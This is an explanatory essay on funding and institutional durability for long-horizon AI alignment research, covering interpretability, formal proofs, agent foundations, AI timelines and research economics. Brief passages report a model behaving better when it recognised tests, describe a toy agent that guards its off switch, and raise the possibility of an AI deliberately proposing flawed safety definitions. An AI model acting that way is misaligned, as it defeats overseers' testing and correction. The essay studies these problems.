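# Which Institutions Can Sustain Alignment Research That Takes Decades to Pay Off

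## What is long-horizon alignment research, and what does it need from a funder?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The Alignment Project describes the goal as AI that operates "according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It is a grant fund of over £27 million, and its backers include the UK's AI Security Institute, other governments, AI companies and foundations. The fund's organisers think today's methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for more powerful systems. People do this research in universities, government institutes, small nonprofits and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

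Much of the work helps with models that already exist. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an example of useful research, because interpretability researchers partly repaired a test that had stopped working while the audit was still under way.

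The payoff lag of a line of research is the time between starting it and being able to use its results. Research is long-horizon if people expect that lag to be ten years or more. Results may come earlier or later than expected, and researchers disagree about whether AI development will leave decades for any such work. Still, quick efforts have not solved some alignment problems, and three lines of work on them show why someone might budget for a long wait.

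### Three lines of work with a long payoff lag

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, often billions of them, and people can't read its behaviour from these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering what the network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code (quoted by the blogger testingthewaters, 2026, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). The ambitious version would explain the whole network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes it as decomposing a model into interpretable components and working out how they interact to support behaviour. An inspector with such an account might find a dangerous tendency before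 the model acted on it.

The obstacle has been that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents several unrelated concepts with the same neurons, so researchers must separate the concepts before they can study them. They do this by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the network's activity as a larger set of simpler features. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025 they judged near-complete reverse-engineering to be "far out of reach", though they would not rule it out given time and investment.

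Less than a year later, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job, and he reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job. testingthewaters adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to company models with unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how they all work together. But if Cammarata is even half right, this research will take less time to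 pay off than it seemed in 2025, and a funder who had fixed a budget based on the 2025 estimate would have got it wrong.

A second line of work tries to define safety properties formally and then prove that a system has them. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, formerly of OpenAI. They argue that tests can find failures but cannot establish that an important class of failure is absent. Cryptography once had the same problem. Designers built ciphers by ingenuity, opponents broke them, and designers patched them. Then researchers defined security mathematically and invented tools, such as public-key encryption and digital signatures, that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI's founders point out that those tools have withstood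 decades of attack and enormous growth in computing power.

In the corresponding programme for AI, researchers would state a safety property exactly, list their assumptions, and then either construct a mechanism that provably has the property or prove that none can exist. If none can exist, they would have to reformulate the problem. They would also have to show that a guarantee about one component still holds when engineers connect it to other models, tools and people. All this depends on the definitions, since a proof covers only the property as written. RESI gives no date for its results. Its founders hope to move fast with the help of AI tools and expect partial results to inform current systems along the way, but they concede that "Foundations take time to mature". The main reason to call this long-horizon research is the cryptographic precedent.

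The third example is agent foundations, the theory of how any goal-directed system must reason and behave, whatever its construction. For example, a system might earn a point for each parcel it delivers and always choose the action with the highest expected score. It can't deliver parcels once it is switched off, so blocking access to the off switch scores higher than leaving the switch alone, even though nobody designed the system to preserve itself. An obvious fix is to award points for shutdown, but this makes the system indifferent to shutdown only if the award exactly matches the score it expects from staying on. If the award is too small, the system still does better by guarding the switch, and if it is too large, the system does best by pressing the switch itself. The designers would have to keep adjusting the award as the system's expected score changed from hour to hour.

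The missing property is corrigibility, a stable willingness to accept correction and shutdown. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists six research agendas that could address it, compared with 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. Related questions include how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and about mathematical facts it has not yet had time to work out. *Technical AI Safety Research*, an unsigned online guide, rates agent foundations as high-risk and high-reward, with less empirical progress than other agendas. That rating fits, because the work gives a funder few intermediate products to look at.

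### Why more people may not help

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for agent foundations, argued in *A note about differential technological development* that funders cannot speed up some parts of alignment research by hiring more people. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AI as capable as people across the board is 26 years away, then anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

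Thirty-six people can complete the 900 person-years of parallel work in 25 years, while four more work on the serial pieces. A staff of 40 can therefore finish on the earliest possible date, and hiring more researchers would save no time. With a very large five-year grant, researchers would finish the parallel work but only a fifth of each of the four serial pieces.

Soares thinks serial work is common wherever researchers lack the right concepts. In his reading of the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics, fields often form around subtly bad framings. A new generation then learns the half-right version well enough to see what is wrong with it, and is young enough to start again. If alignment needs three rounds of this, no crash programme will fit them into five years. He puts observing how current models behave at the parallel end, since many people can do it at once, and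 theoretical work at the serial end. Much current alignment research falls somewhere between.

One reader of the post objected that its examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up dramatically in wartime. Someone replied in the same discussion that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that somebody has to invent the framework before many engineers can work on it in parallel. Another reader doubted that a full theory is necessary. A rough craft of alignment might suffice if it always stayed a little ahead of the systems it had to control, with each aligned generation of AI helping to align the next. Funders who expect this craft to keep up have little reason to pay for pieces of research that take 25 years, but those who expect it to fail at some level of capability have reason to spend most of their money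 on them.

The boundary between serial and parallel work can also move. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research as a technology, so progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them together. Its example is a robot factory, where engineers must repeatedly find, install and test improvements. Extra staff cannot remove the waiting, but a sufficiently accurate simulator could, by letting engineers test many changes at once. Teams of AI agents may do something similar for parts of alignment research, such as checking proofs or running experiments on neurons. Whether they can also shorten the search for the right concepts matters more to Soares's argument, because he attributes the 25 years to that search.

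### What it takes to sustain a programme

Funding has to continue until the research pays off. Either the funder or the host, the organisation that employs the researchers, can fail while the other is healthy. A foundation may lose interest in a thriving institute, or a company with a willing sponsor may be sold. Cancellation means that somebody ends the programme or its funding stops.

A programme also has to keep its research direction. In a redirection, it keeps its money and name but moves to work with a shorter payoff lag. Lindsey announced such a shift in December 2026, writing that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to research likely to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Other redirections may go unannounced, and an outsider who watches only budgets and headcounts will miss them. A redirection can be the right decision given what the researchers have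 learned, but the long-horizon work has still stopped.

Researchers have to stay, or at least hand over to successors who can carry on. This follows almost directly from the serial argument. A half-built framework exists largely in the heads of the few people building it, and if they scatter when a grant lapses, the next grant does not recover the years they spent on it. Twenty-five years is also most of a career, so a host institution needs some way to train the people who will finish the work.

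The ability to stop failing lines of research is in tension with the other requirements. Nanda and colleagues describe how hard this was with sparse autoencoders. The team's main measure of progress was how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the studied model's activity at a given level of sparsity. Their measures improved, but nobody could say what a given level of accuracy meant for the original research question, and after the first six months the team felt it had learned little either way. It learned far more from tasks with a checkable outcome. For instance, the researchers had predicted that a detector built on the sparse features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

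A critic replied beneath the post that asking how research will pay off, or whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have forecast the uses of their theories before they had them. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both can be right, and the sparse autoencoder case suggests how a funder can allow for both. The team complained that the work was not settling the question it was meant to settle. A funder who demands a product will stop every long-horizon line of research, including the good ones, but a funder can still ask a 25-year programme whether it has ruled anything out in the past three years.

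### The arithmetic of survival

How likely is any host to last long enough? Suppose that its chance of disappearing is the same every year. Let *h* be its half-life, the time in which half of all such organisations disappear. The probability that it lasts *t* years is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 10 years, 30 years means three halvings, which leaves 12.5%. With a half-life of 50 years the figure is 66%.

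*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) measures the half-life of companies listed on North American stock markets, using sales reports from more than 25,000 companies between 1950 and 2009. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) follows 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. *Colleges Are Closing. Who Might Be Next?* (Kelchen, Ritter and Webber, 2025) counts closures of American colleges between 1996 and 2023. If each type of institution faces a constant yearly risk of ending, these records imply very different odds of lasting 30 years.

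| Organisations | What counts as death | Record | Implied 30-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | The company stops reporting sales | Half-life about 10 years (estimates from 7 to 12) | 12.5% (5% to 18%) |
| US federal agencies | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 251 of 426 gone by the end of 1997 | About 31% |
| US private nonprofit four-year colleges | The main campus closes | 7.1% closed in 28 years | About 92% |
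| US public four-year colleges | The main campus closes | 0.2% closed in 28 years | Over 99% |

The company figure is less alarming than it sounds, because mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8%. A laboratory can outlive the sale of its parent, though the new owner will have made it no promises. The lowest half-life, 7 years, comes from a method that counts only companies that both appeared and vanished within the period, which excludes the longest-lived. The methods that include companies that still existed at the end give 10.5 to 12 years. Daepp and colleagues found that the yearly risk hardly changes with a company's age, as the formula assumes. On that evidence, the fact that a company has lasted 40 years is no reason to expect it to last 30 more.

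Lewis set out to refute the belief that government agencies never die. Herbert Kaufman's earlier study found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it left out agencies that were both created and terminated between its two reference years, 1923 and 1973. Lewis reports that 62% of the agencies in his own data were terminated, but his counts, 251 of 426, work out to 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Many of the agencies were still young in 1997, so this share doesn't measure how long agencies survive. Dividing the 251 terminations by the 6,550 agency-years in his data gives a termination risk of about 3.8% a year, or a half-life of roughly 18 years. This is a crude average, because the risk changes markedly with an agency's age, as *Political Learning from Rare Events* found for American agencies of the same period.

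When a government agency is terminated, its function usually passes to another agency, so a research programme might survive its host's abolition. Lewis excluded research and educational bodies, among them the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so his termination rate applies to government laboratories only by analogy. He also found that agencies Congress created by statute faced about half the termination risk of those the executive set up on its own authority, and this difference may apply to laboratories better than the overall rate does.

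Universities look like the safest hosts by a wide margin, and the colleges that close tend to be small and dependent on tuition. But this safety is fairly recent. *What Greater Freedom in a Higher Education System Produces*, in Christian Scholar's Review, cites Donald Tewksbury's 1932 count of colleges founded before the American Civil War. In 15 of 16 states, more than half had closed, and in Ohio 17 of 43 survived. *When Colleges Close* (2013), a historian's post on the blog The Pietist Schoolman, gives losses for each decade of the twentieth century. Compounding them puts survival at about 65% for the three decades from 1900 and 92% for the three from 1980. The old universities that people cite as proof of endurance are the survivors of a much larger group, so a new alignment institute may have more in common with an Ohio college of 1850 than with Harvard.

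All these records concern the host, but a university can stand for centuries while institutes inside it open and close, so the programme's risk has to be estimated separately. Suppose that a surviving host has a 5% chance each year of cancelling or redirecting the work. The programme then has a 21% chance of lasting 30 years, even if the host is certain to survive. If the host has a 50-year half-life, its own chance of surviving 30 years is 66%, which lowers the programme's chance to about 14%. With three such programmes in separate hosts, the chance that at least one lasts is 37%, provided that no single recession or change of fashion affects all three.

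The 5% yearly risk of cancellation or redirection is an assumption, but the following comparison does not depend much on its exact value. Moving the programme from the 50-year host to one as durable as a private nonprofit college raises its chance from 14% to 20%. Keeping the same host but cutting the yearly risk to 1% raises it to 49%.

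## Is there still time for research that takes decades?

These odds matter only if there are 30 years to plan for. If AI systems overtake the best human experts within three years, alignment research that pays off in the 2040s will come too late to make those systems safe, however long the institution hosting it lasts. Several prominent forecasters now think a timeline like this is likely.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform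 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The most important evidence Lifland and colleagues cite is a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

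They then extrapolated in several simple ways and mostly got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the recent growth in research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate. Another extends the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Several of the methods rely on recent data from this one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Outsiders also cannot check much of that data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

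Even if the dates are right, how fast AI improves afterwards is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly shortened his forecasts after reading the report, but he moved only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration once AI does all AI research. Progress has doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments. A shortage could still slow it later, which would give alignment researchers some years to work with very capable AI before it far surpassed them.

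### What task lengths measure

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this trend continued, the task length would reach 25 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, in about three years.

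That extrapolation stretches the measure too far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks behind the original trend as self-contained, well specified and scorable by computer. The human times come from people who, much like new hires, have little background in the particular task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time is more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every variation when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times.

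Some of METR's new tests more closely resemble long-horizon research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design within a year, so this weakness may not last.

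There is a similar gap inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same and the internal figures doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag the extrapolations by about 18 months. The gap could add decades only if it widened. Naam finds that it is widening, since OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence for planning either way.

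### Slower change outside the laboratory

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit social transformation more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

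This argument leaves less time for long-horizon alignment research than it might seem. Slow adoption by hospitals does not delay a dangerous system inside the company that trained it. The argument supports a timeline of decades only if serious harm requires wide adoption, or if AI remains poor at open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues also treat alignment as one of many defences and call society's resilience the most neglected. A reader they persuade may conclude that there is more time for alignment research but that less depends on it.

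### Working for a date nobody knows

The forecasts have moved a great deal in a single year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure the two later revised to about 75%. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's forecasts barely changed in August, and its members reported feeling somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The November revision came less than three months later.

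Other forecasters have had similar trouble. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because a new model had already scored about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

With forecasts this unstable, a funder has some reason to support work suited to several possible arrival dates for AI beyond human level. If the funder sees a 20% chance that such AI is more than 25 years away, a 25-year programme is worth a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to finish in time. It can still be worth funding if, when it does finish in time, it does more than five times as much good per pound as work that helps immediately. If the chance is 2%, it has to do more than 50 times as much. The funder's decision therefore depends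 on how likely the later dates are, and the arguments about 2027 and 2028 have little bearing on that.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when such work does the most good. People who work long before a danger arrives cannot yet see what form it will take, which favours waiting. But Ord thought that some efforts gain from an early start, because a field's direction is easier to change while it is young, and because it takes time to build skills and to increase the number of people working on a problem. In its first years, a new institute for long-horizon research mostly helps to set the field's direction, train people and recruit more of them, whatever its researchers find.

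In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that funders may be spending too little on preparing for AI that arrives soon, even if they think early arrival is relatively unlikely. He reasoned that a larger field will have many years to prepare if AI comes late, while only people working now can help if it comes soon. This is a good argument against most long-horizon projects, since somebody can do them later. It is weaker against serial research, because a much larger field that starts on a 25-year problem 15 years from now will still need 25 years.

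### Doing the research faster

Serial work takes so long partly because people do it. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could work on alignment too. In September, the company reported that it already had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). People still chose the research priorities, and the intern is unreliable even on much shorter tasks. OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

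A simple formula shows what such help might do for a long programme. Let *L* be the programme's length in years without AI, *s* the year in which AI begins to help, *k* the factor by which it speeds work up, and *f* the share of the remaining work to which this applies. The programme then ends after

T = s + (L − s)(1 − f + f/k)

years. Take a 25-year programme and a fivefold speed-up from year 3. If AI speeds up all the remaining work, the last 22 years shrink to 4.4 and the programme ends after 7.4 years. If half of the remaining work still goes at the old pace, that half takes 11 years and the other half 2.2, so the programme ends after 16.2 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the programme would take 14 years. Past a certain point, faster AI helps very little unless it can also do more of the work.

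How much a programme is delayed by waiting three years for AI help depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI can speed up all of it, waiting delays the end by about seven months, from 7.4 years to 8. If AI can speed up only half, researchers who wait finish after 18 years. Those who start now finish after 16.2 years if they work evenly on both halves. If the work allows them to begin with the half that AI cannot speed up, they finish after 15, three years sooner than if they had waited.

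The best evidence about which parts of alignment theory will be slow comes from mathematics, where AI has recently done work that many people expected to take decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can efficiently approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. So AI can produce new ideas in theoretical work, not just check many cases quickly, and a funder should no longer assume that a hard, well-posed problem will take a generation.

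These problems, however, came with exact statements. Mathematicians had agreed on what would count as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture long before anyone had one, and a proof checker could confirm the result. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement of corrigibility. They first have to find a definition that excludes dangerous systems and admits useful ones, and a proof checker cannot confirm that they have found it. AI might still help a lot by proposing definitions and searching for systems that meet them but behave badly. The mathematical results make this more plausible, but they do not test it.

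Checking definitions is also slow. An AI system that is not yet aligned might propose a subtly bad definition, by mistake or deliberately, and researchers would need to understand the subject well enough to notice. They can rely on a machine-checked proof even if they don't trust the system that wrote it, but they have no equivalent check for a definition. Some of the time that AI saves on proofs will therefore go into checking definitions.

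### Making time

If the research cannot go fast enough, governments or companies could slow AI development until it catches up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, came to this view after many years of theoretical alignment research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Their priorities were now policy first, then public communication, then research. In policy, they wanted above all an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI's agent foundations team left later that year.

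MIRI had been one of the few hosts for research that takes decades. It survived, but it dropped its theoretical work because its leaders changed their minds about how much time was left, not because they had come to value short-term products more. A host that believes the shortest forecasts may end long-horizon research for that reason alone, and the yearly risk of cancellation probably rises whenever forecasts shorten.

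A slowdown now has support well beyond MIRI. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to set joint limits on development, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026). He warned that methods for understanding and monitoring models might not keep up. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the companies could also simply choose to stop. None of this is an agreement, and each company has a reason to let its competitors stop first.

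A pause would also make long-horizon research more urgent. If nobody worked on the hard problems during a ten-year pause, much the same problems would remain at the end. A government that backed a pause without funding the research would only delay those problems, though people might use the delay to strengthen other defences.

### Results along the way

Long programmes can be useful before they finish. Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest case. It has already helped Anthropic test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a funder who had paid for the ambitious version would already have seen some benefit.

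Theory offers less of this. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a procedure that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It was an advance on a central question in agent foundations, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use and has mainly benefited other theorists. If the programme stops there, users of today's AI systems gain very little.

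Vladimir Nesov suggested another use for unfinished work in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. When AI systems become able to do alignment research, people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a very incomplete research agenda gives these systems a direction chosen by people, who would otherwise have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. This fits the evidence from mathematics well. If researchers spend five years turning a vague worry into an exact problem and then run out of money, they may have finished the part that AI could not do for them. The argument depends on somebody having the time, computing power and desire to continue the work, and a company in a hurry may have none of these.

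### How long an institution must last

The table gives the chance that a programme lasts long enough under each expectation. It still assumes a 5% yearly risk that a surviving host cancels or redirects the work. The last column also assumes that the host has a half-life of ten years, as listed companies do.

| What the funder expects | Years the programme must last | Chance if the host is certain to survive | Chance in a listed company |
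|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up the research | 25 | 28% | 5% |
| AI speeds up half the remaining work from year 3 | 16.2 | 44% | 14% |
| AI speeds up all the remaining work from year 3 | 7.4 | 68% | 41% |
| A useful partial result comes after five years | 5 | 77% | 55% |

The research takes decades even though the date of advanced AI is uncertain. A funder betting on a late arrival still needs a host institution that can last 25 years, though it may be right to give it only a small part of the budget.

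If AI speeds up the research, 7 to 16 years may be enough, and companies become much more plausible hosts. They also have the best models and the computing power to run them. But the programme needs people who already understand the problem when AI becomes able to help, so a funding gap in the first three years could do more harm than the host closing in year 20.

A pause has to last as long as the research it protects. If the research programme and the agreement behind the pause each have an independent 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that both last 25 years is about 8%. Any help that AI could safely give during the pause would shorten the research, making it more likely that both last long enough.

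Producing partial results requires the least of an institution. An institution can close after five years without wasting the money, provided its researchers have published what they learned, including which definitions failed and why.

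## Why do companies underinvest in research that pays off late?

If AI shortens long-horizon alignment research to between 7 and 16 years, frontier AI companies could plausibly host it. But a company also has to want the results enough to pay for them, and economists have argued since the late 1950s that companies have little reason to pay for research that is far from a product. *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (Tassey, 2005) distinguishes two forms of the problem, in which companies may spend the wrong amount on research or may fund the wrong mix of it.

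### How much of the value a company keeps

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that basic research often turns out to be useful in many fields. A company that works in only a few of them can use only some of what it discovers, and others get the rest. Nelson also thought that universities and public laboratories were usually better places for basic research, because they are more accustomed to publishing everything they find.

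*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why a market economy would do too little research. The first is that research is risky, and nobody can insure a project against failure without weakening the researchers' incentive to succeed. A large company can run many small projects and let the successes pay for the failures, but Arrow thought this was only a partial remedy.

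His second reason is that companies cannot keep control of what they learn. Suppose a company discovers that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value, it would have to charge everyone who later relied on that property, including a chemist who read about the discovery and tested related metals, and everyone who used the chemist's results. No patent law could make this possible. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Selling the information is difficult too, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

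Third, information costs almost nothing to share. Society does best if everyone can use it for free, but then the company that paid for the research earns nothing back. If the company keeps the information to itself, it may recover its costs, but other people can't build on the work.

These problems are worst for basic research, whose results are mostly used in other research. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that do not depend on profit would have to fund some of it.

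In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of this, but he thought that he and Arrow had made research look too predictable. They had treated its uncertainty as a set of known odds, when often nobody had imagined the path the research would take. He had also come to dislike explaining universities as a response to "market failure", because companies' failings explain little about how universities work. Similarly, companies' weak incentives to fund alignment research don't make other institutions reliable places for it, and Arrow himself cited an argument that governments avoid risky inventions too.

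### The cost of waiting

Suppose that a result will be worth *V* to the world after *T* years. The company captures a share *a* of that value and discounts the future at a rate *r*. The result is then worth

PV = a·V·e^(−rT)

to the company today. The table shows this for a result worth 100.

| Share captured | Discount rate | Result after 5 years | Result after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 86 | 47 |
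| All | 10% | 61 | 8 |
| One tenth | 3% | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| One tenth | 10% | 6.1 | 0.8 |

A low share makes all research less attractive, but a higher discount rate shifts the mix toward quick research. At a rate of 10%, a result 25 years away has to be 7.4 times as valuable as one five years away to be worth the same today, compared with only 1.8 times at 3%.

Even owners patient enough to discount at 3% a year may behave as though their rate were almost 10%, because their company may not last. Listed companies have a half-life of about ten years, which amounts to a 6.9% yearly risk of disappearing. Owners who expect to lose the research when the company disappears should add that risk to their discount rate. They should add less if they expect to sell the company to a buyer who values the research.

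But a company has much more reason to start long research if it expects AI to speed it up. AI might shorten the 25-year programme in the previous section to 16.2 or 7.4 years. At a 10% discount rate, this would raise the present value of the result from 8 to 20 or 48.

Companies and society both prefer to have results sooner. Companies underinvest in slow research only if they favour quick projects more strongly than society does.

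### Evidence from cancer drugs

It is hard to test whether companies underinvest in research that pays off late, because nobody can observe how long a project would have taken if no company started it. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, addressed this problem by studying cancer drugs. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients already live a long time. Survival rates therefore give a rough estimate of the payoff lag, even for drugs nobody has tried to develop.

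In their model, a company has an invention and must decide whether to pay to bring it to market. It may reject slow projects that society would want, because it may be more impatient than society and because patents last for a fixed term, which is 20 years in the United States. Drug companies file for a patent before they begin trials, because a competitor might otherwise file first. Each year of trials then uses up a year of protection.

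Let *T* be the number of years from invention to market and *P* the patent term. Let *δ* be the factor by which society discounts each year, including the risk that something better replaces the drug, and let *η* be an extra factor for the company's impatience, equal to 1 if it has none. The company's discounted years of monopoly profit, as a share of society's discounted years of use, are

S = (1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^T − η^P·δ^(P−T))

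as long as *T* is no greater than *P*. After that the share is zero. If *η* is 1 and the patent term starts when the drug reaches the market, the share no longer depends on *T*, and the bias against slow projects disappears.

Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread took 3 years, while the trial of a treatment for localised cancer, whose patients live much longer, took 18. With *δ* at 0.95 and no extra impatience, *S* is 58% for the first and 10% for the second. If *η* is also 0.95, the figures fall to 36% and 4%. These values of *δ* and *η* are only illustrative, but the funding fits the pattern. A biotechnology company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

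The researchers then matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. They found nearly 12,000 trials for metastatic cancers, where about 10% of patients survive five years, and about 6,000 for localised cancers, where about 70% do. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lost to the cancer, did not weaken the relationship.

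Budish and colleagues used surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that regulators accept in place of survival, to test whether early-stage cancers might get fewer trials simply because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept blood-cell counts and related measures, so a trial can be short even if the patients live for many years. These cancers had 112% more trials than others with similar survival rates, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers did not have more trials, which makes it less likely that they are just easier to study. From the comparison, the researchers estimated that each extra year of lag reduces research investment by 7–23%.

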